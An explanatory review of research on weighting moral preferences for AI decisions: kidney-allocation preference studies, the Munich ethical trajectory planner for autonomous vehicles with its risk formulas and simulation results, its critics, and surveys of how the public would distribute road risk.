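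Models trained on individuals' answers made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the doubly unstable group than for the doubly stable group. The errors also increased with time since training in three of four tests, which is better evidence that some people's preferences changed. If they did, giving recent answers more weight would help, whereas a method for handling noisy answers would need to treat some of them as mistakes. Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers can't reliably tell from choices alone which remedy a given person needs, and suggest also asking people for their reasons.

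### Reasons that a weighted sum cannot hold

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public to ask for those reasons. Participants discussed which features should count and then explained their choices in three comparisons, two of which came from the stability study.

Parts of what they said fit a weighted sum quite well. Some gave each patient points, and many said that assigning weights to features best described their approach, although they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much. Other parts fit badly:

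- Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. One thought it mattered whether a patient had any children, but not whether there were one or two.
- Some made one feature depend on another, such as counting dependents only if the patient was young.
- Several ignored small differences in a feature that they otherwise considered important.

The last habit can produce choices that no scoring formula can reproduce. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents "only if the first factor is close". Suppose "close" means within five years. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, B would gain 15 and has one, and C would gain 10 and has two. This person prefers B to A and C to B, because the years are close in each pair and the preferred patient has more dependents. But A and C are ten years apart, so the person prefers A to C. A formula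 would have to score A below B, B below C, and C below A, which is impossible. A modeller who saw only the answers might mistake them for noise, even though the person followed a consistent rule.

During the conversations, four participants also changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. One first dismissed a patient's working hours after the transplant as irrelevant, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

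Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, and people's explanations don't always match how they decide. But the interviews support Keswani and colleagues' view that a model can be interpretable without reasoning as people do. The method in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) is meant to be interpretable and also reason as people do, by learning a readable rule for each feature instead of assuming a fixed weight. It predicted kidney decisions about as accurately as other approaches, or better.

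### Choosing the questions

A designer who can get only a few answers from each person might want to choose the questions carefully. Active learning uses the answers so far to choose the next question, picking the one that should reveal the most. If someone clearly prefers young patients, for example, the program might stop asking about age alone and ask them to choose between a younger patient who drinks more and an older patient who drinks less.

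But the most informative questions are often close calls, which people also answer least consistently. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated how this and other problems affect two active learning methods. One asks about the pair closest to a tie under the current model. The other, a Bayesian method, picks the question expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. They compared both methods with asking random questions, up to 50 per simulated person.

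| What goes wrong | Result compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Weights change early, five features | Bayesian method recovers and does better, often within 10 to 20 questions |
| Weights change after 20 or 30 questions, ten features | Both methods often do no better, and sometimes worse |
| Person uses rules or interactions that the model lacks | Little or no advantage if the mismatch is large |
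| Random noise added to each comparison of scores | Bayesian method still does better |
| Weights vary randomly from question to question | Almost no advantage |

The two kinds of noise can look alike in a person's answers, but only one removes the benefit of active learning. A change of mind is especially harmful because the program chose its questions to refine weights the person no longer holds. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving early answers less influence if a designer expects people to settle into their views, and using a wider range of models if people may follow rules. Their results come from simulated people, whose preferences were mostly weighted sums, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does.

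### What carries over to road dilemmas

The warning about probability and value applies fully to vehicles because it follows from the mathematics of the choice models. Inconsistency on close calls probably carries over too. In the 2018 study of Moral Machine answers, people took longer over dilemmas the model rated close. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their judgment about sacrificing some people to save others, a choice that resembles swerving. The interactions people described in interviews also have a parallel in the road data, where Agrawal and colleagues found that a fixed weight for each feature missed some strong preferences.

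The exact rates may not apply to road dilemmas. Kidney participants read lists of numbers, such as years gained and years waiting, while Moral Machine respondents saw pictures of people and decided whether a car should change course. Boerstler and colleagues say that results for autonomous vehicles might be very different. Answers to road dilemmas could be more stable if people follow a simple rule such as saving the most lives, or less stable if the wording or picture makes swerving seem more like killing. Testing this would require giving the same people the same road dilemmas on different days.

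The two settings also differ in whether a person can step in when a weight is wrong. Most of the interview participants wanted substantial human oversight of any AI used in kidney allocation, and several wanted a person to make the final decision. A hospital can arrange that, but when a car's brakes fail, there is no time for a person to review its decision.

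## A trajectory planner with ethical weights

A car's designers have to settle such trade-offs before it drives. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that does this with readable weights. The planner was developed at the Technical University of Munich and is open source. Its weights apply to principles for distributing risk, not to traits such as youth or status, so the car needs no information about who anyone is. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work under the same title in 2023, and Geisslinger developed it further in his dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

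The planner is meant for ordinary driving as well as crashes. Suppose a car is between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right increases the risk to the cyclist, and moving left increases the risk to the car's passengers. Carmakers have a commercial reason to protect the people who buy their cars, and a car that always kept a little further from the lorry would endanger cyclists more without anyone noticing.

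### From candidate paths to a decision

The planner repeats four steps ten times a second. It first generates many candidate paths for the next two seconds and estimates the risk to each road user on each path:

R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision, and H is the expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts a most likely path for each road user, surrounded by a bell curve of uncertainty. The harm comes from a formula fitted to US crash records. It estimates the chance of a serious injury, meaning level 3 or higher on a standard medical scale:

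Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

In these formulas, m is mass, v is speed and α is the collision angle. The first formula gives the sudden change in road user A's speed when A hits B. The second uses this change to calculate harm, with constants that depend on where the impact occurs and whether a vehicle protects the person. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg including the bicycle, the cyclist takes about 94% of the change in speed and the car 6%.

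A path's risk to a given person is the highest risk at any moment along the path, because adding up the moments would count the same possible collision many times. But using the maximum means driving beside a cyclist for two seconds can count as no riskier than passing in an instant.

The planner then sorts the paths into levels of validity. The worst are physically impossible, followed by those that lead to a collision, and then those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, R_max. The planner considers only the paths at the best level available, so if any path is within the limit, the car must choose from those that are.

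The third step gives each remaining path a cost. For valid paths this is

J_total = J_Risk + J_Comfort + J_Mobility

where the mobility term penalises slow progress. If no valid path exists, only J_Risk counts. Finally, the planner picks the path with the lowest cost, follows it for a tenth of a second and starts again.

Geisslinger shows the effect of the limit with a simulated car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. With no limit, the car overtakes because the penalty for driving slowly outweighs the added risk. With R_max set to 10⁻⁷, it stays behind the scooter, although nobody programmed a rule about overtaking or safe distances. This result depends on the two-second planning horizon, since with a one-second horizon the planner couldn't properly assess the danger of overtaking.

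Some of the most important ethical settings therefore lie outside the ethical cost function. R_max and the balance between risk and mobility determine how much danger the car may create. The weights on the ethical principles only influence how the car compares risks once that balance is set.

### Four principles in one cost

The 2022 preprint calculates the risk cost as

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

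with one term for each of four principles:

- J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n is the total risk divided by the number of road users, n. Geisslinger and colleagues call minimising it the Bayes principle.
- J_E is the average of the differences |R_i − R_j| over all pairs of road users. It penalises unequal risks.
- J_M = (largest H_i)^γ is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. Minimising it is the maximin principle, which they trace to the philosopher John Rawls.
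- J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ reduces the weight on the risk of people who are responsible for the danger, where r_i is person i's degree of responsibility.

An invented example shows how the first two interact.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Car's risk | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| Average risk, J_B | 0.0300 | 0.0325 |
| Inequality, J_E | 0.0400 | 0.0050 |
| J_B + J_E | 0.0700 | 0.0375 |

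The planner picks A if it considers only total risk. With equal weights on both principles, it picks B, which is slightly more dangerous overall but much safer for the cyclist. Path B's average risk is 0.0025 higher than A's and its inequality is 0.035 lower, so the planner switches to B once w_E exceeds about 7% of w_B (0.0025 / 0.035). Anyone who objects to the result can check the calculation and see which number to change.

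The maximin term is harder to read. Suppose the cyclist has a 10% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 on path A, and a 5% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.6 on path B. The cyclist's risks are still 0.05 and 0.03, but A is better under the maximin principle because its worst possible harm is lower. If all three weights equal 1, the planner picks A when γ is 5 and B when γ is 6.

Equal weights therefore don't give the principles equal influence. J_M leaves out the collision probability, which is usually tiny, so without the power γ, J_M would be far larger than the other terms. A regulator who looked only at the weights would miss γ, which can reverse the decision.

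Geisslinger justifies combining the principles by showing that each can give a bad result on its own. Minimising total risk favours a 50% chance of the maximum harm to one person over a 50% chance of a moderate harm (0.6) to each of two people. Equality favours certain maximum harm to two people over a 10% chance of a minor harm to one person. Maximin favours two certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of the maximum harm to each of two people, even though the second option has a lower total expected harm.

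### When the formula rewards added risk

To assign responsibility, the planner calculates the area that each road user can physically and legally reach. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's area, the cyclist could get there only by breaking a rule and is responsible for avoiding the collision. Motor vehicles always get a small r, because their mass makes traffic more dangerous. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the values for particular violations to future research.

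The preprint's formula has an error in this term. The total-risk term divides each person's risk by n, but the responsibility term subtracts r_i times that risk without dividing it. Between them, these two terms multiply a person's risk by

w_B (1/n − r_i)

which is negative whenever r_i is greater than 1/n. Suppose there are five road users, one of them a pedestrian who crossed on red and has an r of 0.5. Adding 0.01 to the pedestrian's risk then lowers the path's cost by 0.003 × w_B, so the car would gain by endangering that person. The preprint says that its formula never seeks to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit, but this formula can do exactly that.

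The dissertation corrects the error by dividing the responsibility term by n as well. The multiplier becomes w_B (1 − r_i) / n, which is always positive because r_i stays below 1. Geisslinger explains that the planner should consider responsibility when it trades off risks, but should not punish anyone.

However, the equality term can still reward raising the lowest risk without reducing anyone else's, which philosophers call levelling down. If the lowest risk rises slightly, by δ, and the others stay the same, the average risk rises by δ/n, but the equality term falls by 2δ/n because the lowest risk is now closer to the others. The overall cost therefore falls whenever w_E is more than half of w_B, regardless of the number of road users. With equal weights, raising the car's risk on path A from 0.01 to 0.02 would reduce the path's score from 0.070 to 0.065 without making the cyclist any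 safer.

Geisslinger later used weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. These generally avoid the problem, since 0.12 is less than half of 0.53. But responsibility lowers that limit, so if the person with the lowest risk has an r above about 0.55, extra risk to that person reduces the cost even under the corrected formula. This may rarely affect a decision, because few real manoeuvres would raise one person's risk and change nothing else, but it does show that checking each term separately isn't enough.

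### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of simulated driving problems. Some scenarios come from recorded traffic, and others were built by hand to be dangerous. They compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. For this test, they gave the ethical principles equal weights instead of basing the weights on people's answers.

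Geisslinger and colleagues looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner put the car at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but put other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk. In the simulated accidents, however, harm to other road users was similar under both planners. They attribute the difference between the risk and accident results to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

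The other road users follow fixed paths and never react to the car. For example, a driver behind the car won't brake, so some accidents happen that real drivers would probably avoid. Because only the car can react to prevent a collision, neither the preprint nor the dissertation evaluates the responsibility principle.

The dissertation replaces the equal weights with 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35, the averages from an online survey of 247 people. These weights steer a planner, though only in simulation. Geisslinger ran the same 2,000 scenarios and added up the harm from all accidents, on a scale where 1 is the greatest harm to one road user.

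| Planner | Car | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Taking risk into account at all makes by far the largest difference. Even the selfish planner causes little more than half as much harm as the standard one, presumably because a car that avoids collisions to reduce its own risk also avoids harming the people it would have hit.

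Compared with the selfish planner, the survey weights reduce harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 1.91, or 56%. Harm to the car rises by 0.51, and harm to the remaining road users, such as people in other cars, rises by 1.07 (from 3.16 to 4.23). Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car, but most of the harm that moved went to these other road users. Total harm falls by 0.33, which is too small a change to mean much in a single set of simulated accidents.

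The survey weights also perform almost exactly like total risk alone, even though nearly half of the weight is on equality and maximin. They reduce harm to pedestrians and cyclists by another 0.08 and increase the total by 0.31.

Scaling may be part of the explanation. In one survey question, the worst possible harm was 0.6 under one option and 1.0 under the other, and Geisslinger counted this as a maximin cost difference of 0.4. The planner adjusts that cost with γ before applying the weight, so a maximin weight of 0.35 may not mean the same thing in the planner as it did in the survey.

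The principles also often agree. Geisslinger found that the ethical and selfish planners usually chose paths so similar that an observer could hardly tell them apart. In some scenarios, though, the paths preferred by two principles were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. A regulator wanting to know how a car weighs these principles would learn most from these scenarios.

Finally, Geisslinger added the limit on acceptable risk to the planner with the survey weights. The best setting, 10⁻⁵, cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, a reduction about ten times the difference in total harm between the survey-weighted and selfish planners. Total harm was higher, at 12.73, with a stricter limit of 10⁻⁶, probably because the simulated traffic doesn't react when the car slows down or stops. The share of harm borne by each group barely changed. In these simulations, limiting the risk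 the car could create reduced total harm much more than changing how the car distributed risk.

### Critics and later planners

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, published in the same journal as the planner. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise a critique, apparently this one, as arguing that some of the principles have been taken out of context and that they can directly conflict in certain scenarios.

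The first objection seems strongest for maximin. Rawls proposed his principle for the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's whole lives. It isn't obvious that the same reasoning should govern a lane position held for a tenth of a second, especially since the planner's version ignores how unlikely the worst harm is.

The second objection is true but less damaging. Geisslinger's examples show the principles conflicting, and he takes this as a reason to combine them. The path A and B example shows how a weighted sum can settle any conflict, but this doesn't justify the weights. Geisslinger offers the survey as a starting point and acknowledges that an average of people's weights is a compromise rather than a consensus. He suggests that future surveys ask whether people could accept a given setting.

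The critics and the designers also disagree about what the problem is. Geisslinger argues that the planner avoids dilemmas because it distributes risk the same way in every situation. Kirchmair and Paulo have since written a book on dilemmas involving self-driving cars. In *Enter Technico*, a review from a technical viewpoint, Hölzer (2025) calls the book's message that the public has to decide whom to save "a hard pill to swallow".

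*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) reports another criticism, that ethical planners of this kind lack transparency. The critics it cites want to know how designers select the principles, how they resolve conflicts, and how the resulting decisions relate to law and social expectations. The Munich planner's method of resolving conflicts is fairly transparent, because its formula and weights are public. But γ, R_max and the responsibility values also affect decisions, and a reader can't learn them from the three weights.

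Suryana and colleagues propose a separate layer that scores paths after a planner has generated them. Each person affected has reasons, such as safety or saving time, and each path gets a score for how well it serves them:

S = B(w) × (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ)

Here S_i is person i's score for the path and w_i is the weight on that person. The balance factor B(w) equals 1 when all weights are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is zero. It is meant to stop designers from leaving someone out. But B(w) is the same for every path, so for any given nonzero weights it can't change which path the planner chooses.

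In a simulated test of the planner, a car is behind a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. A policymaker cares about lane rules, the driver about time, and the cyclist about safety and comfort. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

That result is strange for a system meant to reflect the cyclist's reasons, but the formulas help explain it. Passing a metre closer than the cyclist wants lowers the safety score by only 18%, and only during the pass. Staying behind lowers the driver's score more and more over time, and can also lower the cyclist's, since being followed is uncomfortable. Although the weights are readable and equal, the functions they multiply largely determine the outcome.

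Tolksdorf and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that the Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. If a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, the car's sensors may show that the gap is safe, but the other driver doesn't know the car is there. Tolksdorf and colleagues say the Munich planner ignores such differences in uncertainty and differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. The second claim conflicts with the preprint, whose harm formula gives a cyclist and a car very different values for the same collision.

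Their own planner calculates the risk of each possible collision from the car's perspective and from the other road user's. An egoistic version minimises the first, an altruistic version minimises the second, and a collective version minimises the average of the two. They simulated 683 CommonRoad scenarios and varied how uncertain the other road users were about what the car would do.

Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic version did worst overall because it put the car at much greater risk. In one scenario, the collective version merged into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't.

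This success follows partly from the study's design, because the collective version minimises the same cost that the study uses to measure total risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, since models of how others predict a car's movements are still at an early stage. The collective cost is ethically close to the Munich planner's total-risk principle and has no separate term for equality or worst possible harm. Its contribution is a different estimate of risk, which a planner with several ethical weights could also use.

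### Why Moral Machine weights don't fit this planner

Kim and colleagues' system and the Munich planner both use weighted sums but otherwise have very little in common, so the system's moral weights may not work if put straight into the planner.

| Moral Machine factor | Counterpart in the Munich planner |
|---|---|
| Number of lives | Sum of risks over road users, ignoring how many people are in each vehicle |
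| Humans or pets | None, because the planner leaves out animals |
| Legal or illegal crossing | Responsibility, r_i |
| Pedestrians or passengers | None directly, but unprotected people get higher harm estimates |
| Age, gender, fitness, status | Deliberately left out, partly because of legal and ethical rules |
| Staying on course or swerving | None |

The last row reflects a difference that Geisslinger and four co-authors described in *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (2021). A trolley has an initial setting that someone has to intervene to change, whereas a planner actively calculates every path, including the one straight ahead. A weight on swerving can therefore be applied only if designers choose some path as the default.

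Even unlimited Moral Machine data could not determine the planner's weights on equality and worst possible harm (maximin), because the two options in each dilemma have the same cost under both principles. If the car must kill either three pedestrians in its lane or two in the other, the worst harm is death either way. Whichever group the car hits, six of the ten possible pairs of people consist of one person who dies and one who survives, so the equality cost is also the same. This is true for groups of any size, as long as everyone in one group dies and everyone in the other survives.

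Designers could still use the Moral Machine weights in the total-risk term by multiplying each person's risk by their weight. If an adult counts for 1.0 and a child for 1.6, the car would allow up to 1.6 units of extra risk to an adult to spare a child one unit. But respondents never agreed to that trade-off between risks. They chose between deaths that were certain, while the planner would apply the weights to probabilities of perhaps one in 100,000, where people might feel quite differently.

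The two formulas treat illegal crossing differently, so this factor is harder to carry over than it looks. Kim and colleagues' model subtracts a fixed amount for crossing on red. If that amount is 0.4, it removes 40% of an adult's weight of 1.0 but only 25% of a child's weight of 1.6. The planner multiplies risk by 1 − r_i, so the same r removes the same percentage for both. A designer would have to decide whether respondents meant a fixed or a proportional reduction, and the dilemmas might not settle that.

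The planner also uses much less information about people. It uses their positions, speeds, directions and estimated masses, and whether they are in a vehicle. Sensors can estimate these, but they can't establish whether someone is a doctor or in early pregnancy. A system might guess age from height and movement, but its errors would then change who receives the extra protection.

Even the information the planner uses is incomplete. If another driver swerves to avoid a vehicle beyond the sensors' range, the planner may assign that driver responsibility for a reasonable reaction. The risk estimates account for uncertainty about where others will go, but not about whether the car has detected them correctly. They also include predicted paths that leave the drivable area, so the planner can underestimate the chance of a collision.

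### How close such weights are to the road

TUM's press release (2023) said that the Munich algorithm had been validated in simulations and that the university would test it in traffic with its research vehicle, EDGAR. The dissertation, accepted in April 2024, still places the work on EDGAR in the future and says that the project did not demonstrate the algorithm in a real vehicle.

Speed is one practical obstacle. On a single core of a laptop processor, the prototype takes about 2.7 milliseconds per candidate path, plus about 107 milliseconds to predict the other road users' movements and calculate the areas they can reach. With 100 candidates, that comes to nearly 380 milliseconds, but the planner is supposed to update every 100 milliseconds. Geisslinger expects a faster programming language and parallel processing to solve this. Applying the ethical weights takes almost no time. Most of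 the added computation goes into estimating risk, which might be worth doing even without the weights.

Another obstacle is how carmakers organise their software. Some systems first choose a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, and then plan the exact path. The Munich planner makes both decisions at once, so a company with a two-step system would have to replace its whole planning stage. The planner has also not yet been tested with the controller that would steer a real car.

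None of this shows what vehicles already on the road do. The blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* reports that a Mercedes-Benz executive said in 2016 that the company's cars would put their passengers' lives first in some crashes. The post presents this as a public-relations lesson and suggests that companies may avoid the subject because openness about their ethics would be a "PR nightmare". That explanation is speculative, and the executive's remark doesn't establish that the software contained a moral weight.

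Geisslinger notes that companies such as Waymo and Cruise have published reports on their safety concepts, largely by choice, but that existing rules provide no way to verify compliance with ethical guidelines. He proposes either requiring companies to disclose how their software meets ethical requirements or testing vehicles in standard scenarios. Disclosure would let outsiders examine the weights, but it could expose trade secrets and works only if people can interpret the software. Scenario tests would also work for a neural network with no readable weights, since the tester only needs to see which path the car takes.

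## Surveys of how the public would distribute road risk

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked people in Germany about small chances of harm instead of certain deaths. In their scenario, which resembles the earlier example of a car between a lorry and a cyclist, braking doesn't remove the choice.

Companies have considered this choice too. Krügel and Uhl cite a Google patent for adjusting a car's position in its lane, for example to keep further from a lorry even if that means driving closer to a small car on the other side. Other patents from Google and Waymo describe comparing actions by their total risk. The patents don't show what the companies' cars actually do or specify who decides how bad each outcome is.

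### Positioning a car between two others

Participants saw a yellow self-driving car between two other vehicles and moved it left or right, in 99 steps, to where they thought it should drive. Krügel and Uhl told them that a collision was very unlikely, but that the chance of hitting a vehicle grew as the car got closer to it. The car could hit only one of the two, and everyone involved would die. The overall chance of a collision was lowest in the middle and rose exponentially towards either side. Red bars under the vehicles showed the probabilities.

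Someone who only wanted to avoid collisions would always choose the middle position between the two cars. If the car on the left carries five people and the car on the right carries one, moving right makes a collision more likely overall but makes the collision that kills five people less likely.

The 1,807 participants, surveyed in December 2021, were representative of Germans aged 18 to 69 by age, gender and federal state. Krügel and Uhl excluded anyone who got either of two control questions wrong. Each participant judged one of 29 situations, which varied in how many people were in the cars on either side, whether the road user on the right was a car or a cyclist, and whether the yellow car was empty or carried the participant.

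### How far people moved from the middle

With one person in each of the other cars, the average position was almost exactly in the middle. When one car had more people, participants on average moved away from it. For an empty yellow car, the fitted line is

distance from fuller car = 50.14 + 2.17 × ratio of passengers

With five passengers in one car and one in the other, this gives 61 steps, compared with about 50 in the middle. The yellow car is therefore just over a fifth closer to the one-person car than it would be in the middle.

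Individual answers varied a lot. The fit statistics Krügel and Uhl report imply a standard deviation of about 19 steps around the line. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of people would have put the car closer to the five passengers than to the one.

Some of this variation is probably imprecision. In a follow-up study, Krügel and Uhl asked 51 people to put the car where a collision was least likely. The right answer was the middle, and the average was 49.5, but the reported standard error implies a standard deviation of 12.5 steps. Most people understood the task, since 99 of the follow-up's 108 participants chose the middle when asked the same thing in words. Because each person in the main survey judged only one situation, the answers can't be used to separate careless positioning from unusual values.

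Respondents gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one person when the car on the other side also had one person, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.088). The difference couldn't reflect cyclists' greater vulnerability, because every collision in the survey killed everyone involved. Krügel and Uhl suggest that a bonus for cyclists could be justified because cyclists impose less risk on others.

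### Accepting risk for others

When participants imagined themselves inside the yellow car, the line became 49.84 + 1.62 × ratio, or about 58 steps at five to one, which was not significantly different from the result for the empty car. Any move away from the middle raised the participants' own chance of dying, so on average they accepted some extra risk to protect a larger group. Tolksdorf and colleagues' collective planner makes a similar trade-off, which they describe as consistent with how people drive.

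Krügel and Uhl contrast this with the "social dilemma" of autonomous vehicles. Krügel explains in a 2024 dissertation, also titled *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, that the term comes from the 2016 surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. People in those surveys approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians and wanted others to use them, but preferred to buy cars that protected their passengers at all costs.

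The two results conflict less than this suggests. The 2016 dilemma was a gap between what people considered moral and what they would buy. Krügel and Uhl asked only the moral question of where the car should drive. People in 2016 also approved of the sacrifice even when they imagined being in the car, though less strongly. A closer test would ask people whether they would buy a car that always stays in the middle or one that moves away from fuller cars.

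The stakes also differ, since accepting a slightly higher chance of a very unlikely crash is much easier than accepting certain death. Krügel and Uhl make this point themselves and propose a replication in which participants lose money whenever "their" car has a collision.

### Agreement across eight countries

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, compared the preferences of almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries. As in Germany, participants positioned a yellow car that was sometimes empty and sometimes carried a passenger.

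In every country, the vast majority of respondents weighed the probability of an accident against its severity rather than simply minimising the probability. Krügel and Uhl report that the balance between the two hardly differed between countries, and that the social dilemma disappeared in all of them. Respondents in every country gave cyclists no bonus beyond what their greater vulnerability accounted for, so the small bonus suggested by the German survey may have been due to chance.

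Countries agreed much more here than in the Moral Machine, where they fell into three clusters. But those clusters differed strongly over age and social status, and the positioning task varied how many people were in each car, not who they were. Countries might disagree just as much about putting an old person at slightly higher risk as about letting an old person die. To find out whether countries agree more when people think about risk, researchers would have to ask about the same features in the same countries, both as choices about risk and as choices about who dies.

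The national averages are similar, but if answers in other countries vary as much as they did in Germany, people within each country differ from one another far more than the averages do.

Some other evidence suggests that ordinary traffic causes less disagreement. In AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, the researcher Dubljević describes a study of low-stakes everyday driving decisions. He says that utilitarians, deontologists and virtue ethicists all reached the same conclusions, and that the findings therefore generalise. That inference seems premature, because agreement between moral schools in one sample doesn't show that different populations would agree. Dubljević says the next step is to test broader populations in several languages.

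### Rating what matters

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and two Dutch universities ask people to rate moral dimensions directly. They want a vehicle to use an "ethical goal function", a utility function with weights based on society's preferences. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way a scenario is presented affects the ratings.

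One group of 103 people saw black-and-white drawings, and another of 101 saw 3D animations of the same scenes. Most participants were university students, and each received €10. In critical scenarios, an empty car had to choose a path after its brakes failed. In non-critical ones, it had to position itself on the road, for example between a pedestrian on one pavement and a wheelchair user on the other. For every scenario, participants rated the relevance of ten attributes from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings.

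| Attribute | Critical, drawings | Critical, animations | Non-critical, drawings | Non-critical, animations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | 4.54 | 4.63 | 3.58 | 3.77 |
| Psychological damage | 3.70 | 3.69 | 2.82 | 3.12 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.54 | 3.67 | 3.28 | 3.72 |
| Pedestrian's moral responsibility | 3.12 | 3.55 | 2.92 | 3.23 |
| Fair innings (a right to a certain number of years of life) | 3.11 | 3.01 | 2.63 | 2.52 |
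| Legality | 2.46 | 2.83 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| Lottery (choosing at random) | 2.39 | 2.48 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 2.34 | 3.81 | 3.11 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 1.84 | 2.34 | 2.27 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.98 | 1.63 | 1.88 |

(The article's text gives slightly different averages for a few attributes.)

The way a scenario was presented could change which of two attributes people rated higher. In the non-critical scenario about damage to the car, people who saw drawings rated damage to the car above physical damage to people (3.81 to 2.66), while those who saw the animation rated physical damage higher (3.38 to 3.11). A designer who used these ratings as weights would get different priorities depending on which format participants saw.

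Gros and colleagues conclude that animations make people more utilitarian, but the evidence fits about equally well with the simpler explanation that animations make most things seem more relevant. In six of the seven significant differences between the groups, the animation group gave the higher ratings, including for social status and the pedestrian's moral responsibility. Caring about who caused the danger isn't especially utilitarian. Viewers of the animations were also less likely to recognise the non-critical scenes as non-critical (50%, compared with 60% for drawings). Gros and colleagues recruited the two groups about a year apart, so differences between the participants may also have contributed.

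The researchers say that they didn't intend to build a goal function from these results, and that the sample doesn't represent the wider population. About half of the participants who saw drawings and 64% of those who saw animations thought the ten attributes fully described the car's decision. Others suggested adding environmental damage and sustainability.

### From a survey answer to a cost-function weight

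Suppose a designer wants to use the German answers to decide how much more a collision with a five-person car should cost than one with a one-person car. Let x be the yellow car's distance from the fuller car, on a scale where the two distances add up to 100. Suppose too that each step closer to a vehicle multiplies the chance of hitting it by r. If people choose the position that minimises the weighted sum of the two collision probabilities, then

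w_five / w_one = r^(2(x − 50))

At 61 steps, the exponent is 22, and the weight depends heavily on r:

| Rise in collision chance per step closer | Implied weight of the five-person car |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 2.9 |
| 7.6% | 5.0 |
| 10% | 8.1 |

Krügel and Uhl describe the curve only as exponential, so these values of r are assumptions. With a rise of 7.6% per step, people would be minimising expected deaths. The same r fits the answers for the occupied car quite well, because it implies a weight ratio of 3.2 and a collision there would kill either six people or two, a ratio of 3.

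With a rise of 5%, someone minimising expected deaths would choose 66 or 67 steps, more than the average of 61. People might count five deaths as less than five times as bad as one. They might also want everyone to face similar risks, which favours the middle of the slider. The Munich planner has separate weights for total risk and equality, and a single slider position can't determine both. Asking people about several probability curves and numbers of passengers could help separate the two weights.

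Even with r fixed, the implied weight depends on which data the designer uses. When the fuller car was on the left, the fitted line for five to one gives 65 steps instead of 61, which raises the implied weight from 5 to about 9. Part of the difference may be chance, but a weight on human lives presumably shouldn't depend on which side of the road the people are on.

The survey also can't determine the overall size of the weights. Weights of 5 and 1 produce the same position as weights of 50 and 10, but in a planner that also penalises slow progress, the larger weights would make the car give up more time for safety. To determine the scale, researchers would have to ask how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk.

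The car would then need a count of the people in each vehicle, which its sensors may not be able to provide. Krügel and Uhl suggest that connected vehicles could exchange these counts. If only some vehicles did so, a designer would have to decide how many people to assume are in the others.

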